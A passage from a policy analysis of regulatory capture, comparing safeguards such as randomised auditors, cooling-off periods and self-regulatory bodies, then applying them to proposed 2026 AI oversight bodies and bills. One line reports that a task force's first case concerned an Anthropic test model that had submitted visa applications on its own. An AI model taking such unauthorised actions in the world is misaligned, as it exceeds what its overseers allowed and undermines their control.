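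In 2025 the European Commission eased some of its AI policy by withdrawing a proposed directive on liability for AI. This removed a possible future cost, but the directive had never taken effect, so it cannot have slowed AI development much.

### Why six weeks may mean two or three days

Even Anthropic's delay, the longest in the table, may barely change when dangerous AI arrives. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) says the AI Futures Project's median estimate of that change, two to three days, is probably slightly too low.

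Anthropic postponed pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge amount of data, but continued its other research. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) sets out the principle behind such estimates: a measure slows AI only if it reduces an input to AI development, such as computing power, experiments or labour, or makes developers use that input less efficiently. Postponing a run leaves the researchers at work and the chips free for experiments. When the run starts, it can use what they have learned.

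The estimate implies how much progress the group expects Anthropic to lose:

delay to capabilities = length of the pause × share of progress lost

Two to three days out of 42 is 5% to 7%. At the same share, Fable's 18 days under export controls would have delayed the technology by about one day, and the delay for GPT-5.6 would have been shorter. Both cases held back release rather than training, so the true share could be higher or lower, but the estimate illustrates why a release delay shouldn't be treated as an equal delay to the technology.

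In the same model, measures that restrict research cause longer delays. Anthropic is also experimenting with a 14-day wait before it uses each new frontier model to develop better ones. Lifland estimates that keeping this up throughout the period when AI is rapidly improving AI would delay AI that can fully automate AI research by about two weeks, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about four. The wait has a larger effect because it withholds the newest model's work from research, and does so again with every generation. Larsen and Dean estimate that limiting research on new capabilities to 15% of a company's computing power from January 2027 would delay AI progress by about a year.

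These figures come from forecasters who expect AI to take over AI research soon and want that research paused as soon as possible. Someone who thinks progress still depends mostly on very large training runs would expect Anthropic's delay to slow progress by more than three days, up to the full six weeks. The ranking of the measures also depends on the forecasters' expectation that AI will soon take over the research, because delaying a new model's use in research matters little if the model would not have helped much.

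*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial". He is comparing it with the gaps between the leading American companies, which are rarely more than a few months. If Anthropic led by three months, six weeks would use up half its lead, but the world would still get equally capable AI from a rival at nearly the same time.

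A commenter on that post raised the baseline problem again, suggesting that Anthropic might have finished one round of pretraining and be moving to the next stage of work, in which case the "delay" would be part of its normal cycle. Another commenter noted that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety. On Larsen and Dean's principle, that could slow the company more than the postponed run, because it takes labour away from capabilities work.

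### Which effects are visible

The wish to win a race is the easiest proposed cause of acceleration to document. Scott Kupor, a co-chair of the new task force, told Curi that nobody in the administration disagreed with the president that "we need to win". Officials have also supplied land, permits and contracts. But there is no documented case of a data centre or a model arriving earlier as a result. Researchers could look for this effect by comparing projects just above the permitting order's 100-megawatt line with projects just below it, and checking whether the larger ones began to open sooner after July 2025. They would need to watch for developers who enlarged a project to qualify.

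There are signs that the Commerce Department promotes the AI industry as well as regulating it. When the administration renamed the US AI Safety Institute as CAISI, it also gave the unit the job of guarding American technology against burdensome foreign regulation. Lutnick presented the return of Fable as a way to "strengthen America's leadership in AI". But the department also imposed the harshest restriction any American developer has faced, so it did not always put promotion first.

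Trump partly replaced strict rules with weak ones when he swapped Biden's reporting duties for voluntary reviews. This probably did not speed up AI developers, because reporting a training run takes little time and the voluntary reviews delayed models for longer than the compulsory reports had.

There is no evidence yet that official approval reassures buyers, and the White House weakened any such effect by denying that it had approved GPT-5.6. Sales records could test the idea. If approval matters, hospitals and banks should have been quicker to buy reviewed models, relative to less cautious customers, than they were to buy earlier, unreviewed ones. There are no licences, so they have not concentrated the industry, and the informal version of licensing has so far slowed the leading companies.

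The most useful evidence of how long the government delayed a release would be the date the company had planned before officials stepped in. Developers could give CAISI that date when they hand over a model, and CAISI could publish it after launch. A proposal by Larsen and Dean would help measure effects on research. Companies would regularly disclose how they divide their computing power between customers, safety work and new capabilities, and an independent auditor would check the figures. If a review slowed the frontier, the figures should show less computing power going to new capabilities. If that amount held steady through the 18 days without Fable, the shutdown probably did Anthropic little harm beyond the loss of customers.

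## Which institutional designs reduce capture

Lawmakers who set up a regulator decide what other duties it has, who pays for it, who checks firms on its behalf and where its staff may work afterwards. Each decision can close one route to capture and leave others open. For example, an official who is banned from later taking an industry job may still get all their technical information from the company they regulate. Researchers have tested a few safeguards in studies with a good comparison, but the evidence for most of the others comes from the history of one or two disasters.

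### Splitting up the offshore drilling regulator

An agency with a dual mandate has its own reason to go easy on an industry, even if no firm lobbies it. As Carrigan notes in *Reform in Real Time*, the roughly 1,600 staff of the Minerals Management Service leased the seabed to oil companies, collected the government's share of the money and regulated drilling. One lease sale in 2008, which included the site of the well that later blew out, attracted $3.7 billion in bids, a measure of success that no safety inspection could match.

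The Deepwater Horizon explosion of April 2010 killed 11 people. The national commission that investigated it found that the offshore oil regulator had "a built-in incentive to promote offshore drilling" from its creation, according to Safety+Health's *Blame to go around*. Honigsberg (2011), in *Conflict of Interest That Led to the Gulf Oil Disaster*, writes that the regulator issued deepwater permits in violation of its own regulations, granted hundreds of exemptions and let companies draft rules that suited them.

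The Interior Department broke up the agency a month after the spill began. It gave revenue collection to one office, leasing to a second, and drilling permits and inspections to a third. According to ENR's *Oil-Spill Panel Seeks Industry, Federal Actions*, the commission's two chairmen thought the first version of the split did not go far enough because all the divisions still reported to the same senior official.

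Nobody can say how much safer the split made drilling, because the department tightened its rules on well design at about the same time and other oil companies had just seen BP lose tens of billions of dollars. The commission also blamed the blowout on mistakes by BP and two contractors, and said the regulators lacked the expertise to keep up with them. A separate safety bureau with too few engineers would have had the same problem. A split also doesn't shield the new bureau from politicians. If Carrigan is right that voters and legislators pushed the old agency to favour production, they could push its successor the same way once they forget the spill.

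The main drawback of splitting an agency is weaker coordination. Officials who lease the seabed decide where companies will drill, and after a split they may do so before the safety engineers have seen the plans. This drawback seems small compared with the benefit of removing an obvious conflict of interest. But the break-up of the Atomic Energy Commission is just as hard to interpret, so the case for separation rests more on common sense than on measured results.

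### Boeing employees who worked for the regulator

Separating the promotion of an industry from its safety regulation may not be enough to prevent capture. Congress gave the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) the duty of both promoting civil aviation and keeping it safe, then removed the promotional duty in 1996. Two decades later the FAA approved the Boeing 737 MAX. Two of the planes crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people.

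The FAA delegated much of its checking to Boeing. Congress had told the agency to let manufacturers do some certification work, Good Morning America reported. About 1,500 Boeing employees reviewed designs on the FAA's behalf while Boeing paid their salaries and decided their promotions.

Both crashes involved software that pushed the aircraft's nose down when a faulty sensor showed it climbing too steeply. In 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when the software misfired in a simulator, while federal guidelines assume that pilots respond within four. Boeing did not tell the FAA about the test and had no legal duty to. In 2016 one of the employees acting for the FAA raised concerns inside Boeing but never passed them on to the agency, according to Business Jet Traveler.

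The House Transportation Committee's *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020) blames Boeing's engineers and managers as well as "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA". Plane & Pilot's *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle* adds that FAA managers sometimes overruled their own technical experts. Delegation to Boeing explains only part of the failure, because limiting it would not have stopped FAA managers from overruling those experts.

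The committee's Democratic majority wrote that report. An expert group appointed by the Republican transportation secretary warned instead that radical changes could undermine the collaboration behind "the remarkable level of safety" of recent decades, according to FreightWaves' *Experts’ review defends FAA certification process that approved 737 MAX*. The FAA's acting head told the Senate in 2019 that doing without delegation would take about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion.

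Congress kept delegation but restricted it. A 2020 law requires the FAA to approve each person a manufacturer chooses for this work, forbids managers from pressuring them, and requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information. The law also set up an expert panel. Its 2024 report, the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes*, found that Boeing had reduced the opportunities for retaliation but not removed them. Managers could still retaliate through an employee's pay or by ranking them higher for layoffs.

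In September 2025 the FAA let Boeing resume issuing final safety certificates for some new aircraft, alternating weeks with the agency's own inspectors. This could provide a comparison between delegated and direct certification, which the debate has lacked. If the aircraft Boeing cleared have more faults than those the FAA cleared, delegation is the likely reason, provided Boeing did not choose which aircraft were certified in which week.

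### Auditors in Gujarat

A regulator without enough staff can make firms hire outside auditors instead, but an auditor usually depends on the firm for its next contract. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a way to reduce this dependence with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat.

Gujarat requires yearly audits of factories with a high potential to pollute. The auditor visits three times, measures air and water pollution, and reports to the regulator. The system already had safeguards on paper. Auditors had to be qualified and be recertified every two years, could audit a factory for at most three years in a row, and could lose their certificate for filing a false report.

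But the factory still chose the auditor and paid the bill. Factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, or roughly $480. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees to carry out, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

The researchers randomly assigned about half of 473 factories to a new system with four changes:

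- The researchers picked the auditor at random, and the factory had to accept the choice.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover an honest audit.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat readings. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

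Engineers also repeated some readings at factories under the old system and found that auditors had underreported pollution. Auditors reported that 93% of these factories met the limit for particles in the air, but the repeat readings put 59% of them above it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, at 75% to 100% of it, compared with 19% of the repeat readings.

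The repeat readings showed that actual pollution did not cluster just below the limit as the reported figures did. This ruled out two explanations that would have been consistent with accurate figures, that factories cleaned up exactly as much as they had to, or that a captured regulator set the limit where most of them could just meet it.

Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system cut this by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more honestly at the factories in the new one, so the improvement came from the auditors' incentives rather than from better auditors.

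About six months after the last audit, factories in the new system were also polluting less than the comparison group, by 0.21 standard deviations. For one common measure of organic water pollution, that would be a difference of about 43 milligrams per litre, compared with a legal limit of 30. A few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group account for part of the gap. Capping the highest 1% of readings reduces it to 0.11 standard deviations, which is only just statistically significant.

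The share of readings within the limit hardly changed, because nearly all the improvement came from the dirtiest factories. Honest audits reduced pollution only where the regulator was likely to act on them. The regulator threatened closure or cut off power in over 70% of cases where a factory exceeded ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where it exceeded the limit by less than half.

The researchers made all the changes at once, so they cannot say how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, when auditors' pay began to depend on accuracy, which suggests that the pay change had its own effect. They also argue that each change depends on the others. An auditor on a flat fee could still take money from the factory if nobody repeated the readings, and repeat readings would achieve less if lenient auditors still won the most business.

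The new system cost about $1,300 per factory, and the researchers tentatively estimated its benefits at $7,300. The experiment lasted only two years, and over a longer period the engineers who checked the auditors might have begun colluding with them. The auditors' work was also easy to check, since two competent people who sample the same chimney should get similar results. A regulator could assign auditors at random in any industry, but repeat checks are less useful where experts can honestly disagree about the result.

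### Credit ratings that issuers pay for

Credit ratings provide evidence from a much more complex kind of audit. Investors used to pay for the ratings, but in the early 1970s the agencies began charging the companies that issue the bonds. John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie compared two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. While Moody's charged issuers and Standard & Poor's still charged investors, Moody's gave higher ratings. After Standard & Poor's switched in 1974, its ratings rose and the gap closed.

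Duflo and colleagues cite later research that supports the same conclusion. One study compared a rating agency paid by issuers with one paid by investors, and found that their ratings differed more where the issuer-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake.

In 2010, after the financial crisis, the US Senate voted for a board that would assign rating agencies to the riskiest kinds of new securities, much like the system in Gujarat. The final law replaced this with a study, and regulators never adopted the idea. In every market Duflo and colleagues knew of, the audited firm directly hires its auditor. The safeguard with the best evidence is therefore almost never used. Audited firms have an obvious reason to prefer choosing their own auditor, but assignment also has a real drawback, because an auditor may need months to learn a complicated company's books. Duflo and colleagues suggest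 assignments of more than a year in such industries.

### Cooling-off periods and better pay

A cooling-off period weakens officials' incentive to favour future employers, an incentive that made patent examiners lenient towards the firms that later hired them. The effect is only partial. If an industry job pays $100,000 a year more than government for ten years, a one-year wait removes only $100,000 of the $1 million gain. The American rule for senior officials is weaker still, because it lets them take the job at once and restricts only their contact with their old agency.

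Even so, Kalmenovitz and colleagues found that officials respond to the rule, most clearly at the SEC. They also estimated from their results that removing every restriction would make agencies almost 3% more lenient and save firms about $340 million a year in compliance costs, according to Drexel's LeBow business school. These are small effects for the whole federal government.

ProMarket's *Closing the Revolving Door Comes With Tradeoffs* (2023) notes the usual objection that strict rules deter talented people from joining government. The same estimates suggest that tighter restrictions would shrink the supply of federal workers by only 0.14%. However, the people who leave would probably be those with the best offers elsewhere, so the loss of skill could be proportionally larger.

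Several American states restrict the jobs that utility regulators may take after leaving office, but these laws appear to have had little effect on electricity prices. One proposal, published on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, is to vary such restrictions by agency and by the person's new role. That seems sensible, since a rule that works for bank examiners may inconvenience army engineers without reducing capture.

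Higher pay is another way to make officials value their government job. Becker and Stigler argued in 1974 that higher pay works only alongside supervision. For an official who would lose $300,000 in future pay if caught doing a favour, a 10% chance of being caught means an expected loss of $30,000. If nobody checks, the expected loss is zero.

Rafael Di Tella and Ernesto Schargrodsky tested this in the public hospitals of Buenos Aires, where in 1996 a new city government began comparing what each hospital paid for basic supplies. Prices fell by 15% in the first nine months and later settled about 10% below their old level. Purchasing officers' pay made no difference at the height of the crackdown, presumably because everyone behaved, but better-paid officers got lower prices later, when monitoring had eased but not stopped. Overpaying for supplies is corruption rather than capture, but the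 lesson about combining pay with checks fits the results from Gujarat.

### Bank examiners who take turns

If one regulator goes easy on a firm, a second may catch what the first let pass. State-chartered American banks have both a state and a federal supervisor, and at many of these banks the two take turns leading examinations. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2012) used this schedule to compare how the two supervisors treated the same bank. Because the law sets the timing, neither the bank nor the examiners could arrange for the lenient supervisor to come when the bank was in trouble.

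Federal examiners lowered a bank's safety rating almost twice as often as state examiners. State examiners then partly reversed those downgrades by raising ratings more often. Banks also reported worse assets and held more capital under federal examiners. States whose examiners were more lenient than the federal ones had more bank failures, and their banks repaid less of the government aid they received.

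The state examiners' leniency may not have been capture. The 2012 version of the study gave industry influence as a possible explanation for some of the differences between states. The published version of *Inconsistent Regulators* attributes the leniency mainly to the weight state examiners gave the local economy, and partly to their resources, and finds no support for the revolving door as a cause. State supervisors disputed some of the data, and their association sent the researchers a formal response (CSBS 2012). Two of the four researchers worked at Federal Reserve banks, so they were comparing their own colleagues with state examiners.

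The cause of leniency matters less to someone designing an agency than the remedy, because a second examiner corrects it whether the first hopes for an industry job or worries about local employment. However, a second examination duplicates work, and a bank that gets a different verdict each time may struggle to know what its supervisors want.

Overlapping regulators reduce capture only if a firm cannot choose between them. Before the 2008 crisis, a lender could pick its federal supervisor by changing its charter. In 2007 Countrywide, a large mortgage lender, moved to the Office of Thrift Supervision, which was funded by fees from the firms it oversaw and so had reason to attract them. Congress abolished that office after the crisis.

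Replacing examiners regularly does not help if the firm chooses the replacements. Under Gujarat's old system, factories chose their own auditors and had to change them every three years, but the auditors still filed false reports.

### A paid place for consumers

The public usually loses to an industry because no individual member of the public has enough at stake to take part in the regulatory process. In 1991 Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite proposed "tripartism" to solve this, making a public-interest group a third party to regulation. The group would have access to all the information the regulator has, take part in negotiations with the firm, and have the same power to sue as the regulator.

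Ayres and Braithwaite wanted to keep the benefits of trust between regulators and firms. A regulator that trusts a company can settle a problem with a phone call instead of a lawsuit, but the same closeness makes capture easier. Adding a third-party watchdog makes capture more expensive. Suppose lenient treatment is worth $10 million to a firm, and favours worth $4 million would persuade the regulator. The firm gains $6 million. If it also has to win over a watchdog that would want $8 million, capture costs $12 million, which is more than the lenient treatment is worth. Ayres and Braithwaite knew that a firm might win over the watchdog cheaply, so they wanted rival groups to be able to compete for the watchdog's role.

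The closest trial of using consumer advocates to reduce capture has been in insurance regulation. Texas has a separate public office that argues for policyholders when insurers want to raise their rates. The national association of state insurance regulators supports a group of consumer representatives who attend its meetings. In a chapter of Carpenter and Moss's book, the legal scholar Daniel Schwarcz found that such advocates had influenced some decisions. His evidence comes from case histories, so we can't tell from it what regulators would have decided without the advocates.

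California makes insurers pay the costs of outside groups that contribute substantially to a rate decision. One group, whose founder wrote the law, has collected most of the money. Its supporters credit it with large savings for drivers, while critics say it delays decisions and drives insurers away. The main practical difficulty with tripartism is that somebody has to decide who represents the public, and whoever is chosen then has an interest in keeping the role.

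Public funding for firms' critics would at least reduce the risk that the firms fund those critics themselves, as a Florida electricity company appears to have done. Public-interest groups' lack of success in lobbying the White House suggests that the right to be heard is worth less than the powers Ayres and Braithwaite had in mind.

### Independent budgets and boards

Firms can influence an agency through the politicians who control its money. Rachel Barkow, a law professor, argued in *Insulating Agencies* (2010) that lawyers paid too much attention to whether the president could dismiss an agency's head. A commission could have all the traditional marks of independence, such as fixed terms and members from both parties, and still be unable to resist pressure from its industry. Her example was the Consumer Product Safety Commission, which Congress kept short of money and legal powers. Barkow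 thought the source of an agency's budget, its ability to gather its own data, and limits on where its staff could work after leaving could matter more.

In 2010 Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which gets its money from the Federal Reserve instead of asking Congress for it every year. This arrangement protected the bureau through years of hostility from lenders and their allies. But guaranteed funding does little for an agency whose head does not want to spend the money. In 2025 the president's acting director halted most of the bureau's work, and Congress nearly halved its maximum budget.

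A board with staggered terms could slow a takeover like that, since one president cannot normally replace all its members at once. But this protection depends on the courts. In 2020 the Supreme Court ruled that the president could dismiss the Bureau's single director at will, and in 2025 President Trump dismissed members of several commissions despite laws restricting such dismissals.

Independence also weakens democratic control, because voters cannot easily correct an agency whose budget politicians cannot cut, even if it has been captured. Industry funding does not make an agency independent. The drug regulator's user fees came with deadlines, and the Office of Thrift Supervision's fees gave it a reason to please lenders.

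No study has measured how an independent budget affects capture, but research on drug reviews suggests that the amount of an agency's funding may matter more than its source.

### Brokers who police each other

A self-regulatory organisation (SRO) is an industry body that does much of the regulator's work. The best-known American example is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees securities brokers. It writes rules, inspects and fines firms, and can expel them. A broker can hardly do business without belonging to it. The Cato Institute describes how the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) gained more and more control over such bodies, especially after 1975, moving from "holding the shotgun behind the door to standing in the room".

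Letting brokers regulate themselves gives the government expertise it does not have to pay for. But brokers may be soft on each other, as FINRA's predecessor was on its members. In 1994 the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz found that dealers in 70 of 100 heavily traded Nasdaq shares almost never quoted prices in odd eighths of a dollar. They quoted $10¼ or $10½ but not $10⅜, which kept the gap between buying and selling prices at 25 cents or more and made trading more expensive for customers. After newspapers reported this, dealers in several of the largest shares quickly began using odd eighths.

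The brokers' own regulator had failed to stop the practice. Two academics found the problem, and the SEC, a government agency with real power over the regulator, corrected it. In 1996 the SEC censured the regulator and made it spend another $100 million on enforcement, and the organisation moved its regulatory work into a company separate from the Nasdaq market. Without either the academics or the SEC, the practice might have continued much longer.

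Critics still find FINRA lenient. It gained the power to label high-risk brokerages "restricted", but did not apply the label to any firm in the first year. A consultancy that advises law firms on securities cases thought at least 13 deserved it, according to Fortune (2026). FinTech Global's *FINRA loosens grip as deregulation push accelerates* reports that in 2026 FINRA also extended the time between inspections of certain firms from four years to six and now gives notice of them as standard. Longer gaps could reasonably let FINRA concentrate on riskier firms, but announced visits lack the surprise that the back-checks in Gujarat had.

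The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a pro-business group, raises constitutional objections to FINRA's powers, and in 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that FINRA probably could not expel a firm before the SEC had reviewed the decision. American courts are therefore most likely to question the very powers that make an SRO effective.

In a Roosevelt Institute essay on financial crises and AI self-regulation, Steele (2026) concludes that self-regulatory organizations can be only part of a regulatory system. He also warns against rules that lock in a few incumbents at the public's expense. The Nasdaq case supports both points because the dealers who kept prices high were leading members of the body that was supposed to oversee them.

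### Nuclear operators as hostages of each other

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) is the strongest example in favour of self-regulation. American utilities founded it in 1979, months after the accident at Three Mile Island, because they realised that another accident at any plant could put them all out of business. INPO's teams inspect each plant about every two years and grade it. The grades are confidential, but INPO presents them to a meeting of the utilities' chief executives, and a bad grade can raise a plant's insurance premium.

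Joseph Rees, who studied INPO in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), found that embarrassment in front of other executives was a powerful sanction. But INPO warned the owner of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania about its management for years without success. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) shut the plant after finding that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then bluntly criticised the owner's management to its board, and the company's leaders left. Rees concluded that INPO's influence depended on the NRC's backing.

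American reactors have become much more reliable since INPO began. They produced less than 60% of their maximum output in 1980 and about 90% by the early 2000s, with far fewer emergency shutdowns. INPO is not the only reason, because the NRC tightened its own rules after 1979 and electricity markets later gave owners a stronger incentive to keep plants running.

Chemical companies tried self-regulation without the same backing. After a chemical leak in Bhopal, India, killed thousands, the American industry's trade association launched a safety and environmental programme called Responsible Care. Andrew King and Michael Lenox found that members' factories reduced their toxic emissions more slowly than other chemical factories. The programme had no outside inspections at the time and did not expel companies that ignored its code. Some firms may have joined mainly to improve their reputation.

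The differences between these cases suggest when an SRO is likely to work:

| Condition | Nuclear operators (INPO) | Brokers (FINRA) | Chemical firms in the 1990s |
|---|---|---|---|
| One firm's failure hurts the others | Strongly | Only in a crisis | Somewhat |
| Members can share information without helping a rival | Yes, since most were local monopolies | Much less | Much less |
| Firms cannot easily stay out | Yes | Yes | No |
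| The body inspects members and can punish them | Yes | Yes | No |
| A government regulator can step in | Yes | Yes | Not to enforce the code |

A Lawfare article on AI calls for three of the same things: authority in statute, compulsory membership and government oversight. Covino's *A High Voltage Vision to Regulate AI* also calls for civil society to have a say, and uses the electric grid as a model. The grid's standards were voluntary until Congress made them compulsory, under a federal commission, after a 2003 blackout cut off power to about 50 million people.

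The Deepwater Horizon spill commission recommended a safety body for offshore drilling like the nuclear industry's INPO, separate from the American Petroleum Institute because the Institute lobbies for the oil industry. The industry set up a safety centre in 2011 but put it inside the American Petroleum Institute.

### Ranking the evidence

The table ranks the safeguards by how well researchers have tested them, not by how much they might achieve. A safeguard can rank low and still be worth having, because some, such as splitting up a government agency, can't be tested in a randomized experiment. A cooling-off period ranks high because its effect, though small, is well measured.

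| Rank | Safeguard | Route to capture that it blocks | Best evidence | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Someone else picks, pays and checks the auditor | Auditor's hope of being rehired | Randomised experiment, and one rating agency's switch to charging issuers | Public funding, and auditors who know the firm less well |
| 2 | Cooling-off periods | Official's hope of an industry job | Change in the rules for SEC staff | Possible loss of skilled recruits |
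| 3 | Regulators who take turns | One regulator's closeness to a firm | Fixed schedule of bank examinations | Duplication and inconsistent verdicts |
| 4 | Supervision and real penalties for an SRO | Members' leniency towards each other | Contrast between nuclear, broking and chemical firms | A powerful public regulator is still necessary |
| 5 | Limits on delegation | Firm's control of information | Investigations of the 737 MAX | Thousands more public staff |
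| 6 | Separating promotion from safety | Agency's own interest in growth | Histories of oil and nuclear regulators | Poorer coordination |
| 7 | Funded public-interest groups | Industry's dominance of hearings | Case histories from insurance | Delay, and disputes over who speaks for the public |
| 8 | Independent budgets and boards | Pressure through politicians | Legal argument and a few agencies' histories | Less democratic control |

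## How the AI oversight bodies proposed in 2026 compare

In the first week of December 2026, the White House published deadlines for six AI companies' safety promises, and members of Congress released two bills that would give the government power over the same kind of work. The administration has also considered a regulator run partly by the industry, while the EU and the UK already have public bodies that examine advanced models. Several questions help in judging how easily companies could capture each body: who writes its standards, who picks and pays the testers, who can stop a model's release, where its staff worked before and where they go afterward, who funds it, and whether it must also promote the industry.

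### The Super Intelligence Force and its accord

In September 2026 President Trump agreed on an AI safety accord with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI, but not Microsoft or Amazon. The companies promised stronger internal security controls, independent safety evaluations and board oversight, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success*.

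A new task force, the Super Intelligence Force, oversees the accord. Trump put the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission at its head (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). The director, Jay Clayton, is the chair. In mid-October, *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reported that the Force had adopted its charter. That gave it 120 days, until about 12 February 2027, to decide how the government should handle AI.

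*Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) describes the Force's early work. The Force asked the president's science advisers for a report on cybersecurity, biological risks and control over models. Emil Michael, the defence undersecretary and one of the Force's vice chairs, is building a system for companies to report breaches, hacks and ways around their safeguards. The Force's first case concerned an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. The Force did not discuss any new laws or rules at its first official meeting.

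The September accord had no deadlines. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists those the companies accepted in December. Each company pledged to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December 2026. Each also pledged to have minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027, and to aim to have an independent board committee meet by then to review compliance. The pledges are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditor to finish.

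Each company therefore writes its own standards, picks and pays its own auditor, and decides whether to release a model. Auditors in Gujarat filed false reports under a similar arrangement, even though a regulator could take away their certificates.

The Force's leaders have warned that delayed notification and inadequate corrective action by companies "will not be tolerated". Their strongest enforcement powers, such as the export controls that took Fable offline in June, lie outside the accord. Officials decide whether to use those powers, and the Force's stated purpose includes keeping the United States ahead in AI. One vice chair, Scott Kupor, is a former managing partner at Andreessen Horowitz, the investment firm whose founders gave $50 million to Leading the Future. That doesn't show that he favours the industry, but the Force has so much discretion that its decisions depend heavily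 on who runs it.

The best argument for the accord is its speed. The companies should have auditors within about three months of signing, long before any federal law could take effect. Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer of the National Security Agency who wrote the Council on Foreign Relations article, thinks self-regulation can work if the government and other groups help set the standards. Others want more, including Senators Maria Cantwell and Mike Rounds, who are from opposite parties and wrote to Clayton asking for a comprehensive approach (Senate Commerce Committee, *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach*).

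### An industry regulator on the brokers' model

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body modelled on FINRA, the self-regulatory organisation for American brokers. Developers would submit a model up to 30 days before release, and the body would test it for dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive abilities. Testing would be voluntary at first, but would later be required before any company could deploy a frontier model in the United States. These details come from the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*.

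The administration was considering something similar. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reports that the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had helped develop a plan for an independent regulator that would report to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The plan would give a larger part in setting standards both to Wall Street firms that were worried about AI-assisted hacking and to AI companies that were tired of unpredictable reviews. It left open which tests the regulator would use and who would fund the regulator. Hassabis wanted the industry to pay and independent technical experts to sit on the board.

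OpenAI's Sam Altman, SpaceX's Elon Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella all praised Hassabis's plan. Agreement among such bitter rivals is a mild warning sign of capture, although they may have preferred a known process to another surprise like the one in June. The September accord encouraged its six signatories, including Anthropic, to "meet regularly to establish standards and best practices". Nguyen expects Clayton, who oversaw FINRA when he ran the SEC, to treat this as permission to form an AI SRO.

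Six members are very few for such a body. Nguyen credits FINRA's legitimacy partly to its thousands of members, which make it harder for a few firms to take over. He would add banks and hospitals that use AI, government laboratories and public-interest groups. They would advise on standards and could appeal to a government overseer if the SRO ignored them. This is a weaker version of Ayres and Braithwaite's tripartism, because the outsiders could not sue.

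Nguyen and co-authors Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy had already compared industry funding to issuers paying for their own credit ratings. They proposed that no money from an AI company should influence the standards, though companies could pay for shared testing equipment. That would protect the definition of a safe model, but the evaluators who apply it need the same protection, because a strict standard does little good if they want to please the company.

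The 2026 proposals also raised two problems that overseeing brokers never did. A body with early access to every frontier model would be one of the world's most valuable targets for spies. And because there is no settled science of testing these models, an evaluator can defend almost any verdict on a borderline case.

David Sacks objects to government approval itself. After the Chinese company Moonshot released a strong model in July, he criticized America for "tying itself in knots" over AI, partly by pushing for such approval.

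As with the nuclear operators, a disaster at one AI developer could bring severe restrictions on all of them, which favours an SRO. But AI developers compete for the same customers, so a rival could use what it learned from a safety review. The SRO's success would probably depend on how willing the SEC was to overrule it, and the SEC has no experience of testing AI models.

### Three bills in Congress

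Members of Congress have proposed three bills on frontier AI. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) note with some surprise in *The strongest AI bills yet* that none of the bills would override stronger state laws.

**The FRONTIER Act** has changed the most. It grew out of a June 2026 draft that covered developers with more than $500 million in revenue, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Under that draft, CAISI would have licensed private bodies, called independent verification organisations (IVOs), to check whether developers met safety requirements. The Institute for Law & AI says IVOs would have regularly evaluated whether a company was doing enough to reduce its risks.

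Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), it would cover anyone who had trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later modifications. They would have to publish information about their models and report incidents. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, a developer with $50 million in revenue that had spent $1 billion on AI development over three years would also have to register, publish a safety framework and pay for a yearly independent audit. That spending averages $333 million a year, a third of the threshold in Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample wording.

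The sponsors said that tying the tiers to spending would let smaller innovators build technology "instead of navigating unnecessary federal red tape" (Office of Rep. Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*). Obernolte also wanted uniform national rules (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026), and the July version would have overridden state law on three subjects. Trahan's later revision leaves stronger state laws alone, and Obernolte has not formally signed on to it.

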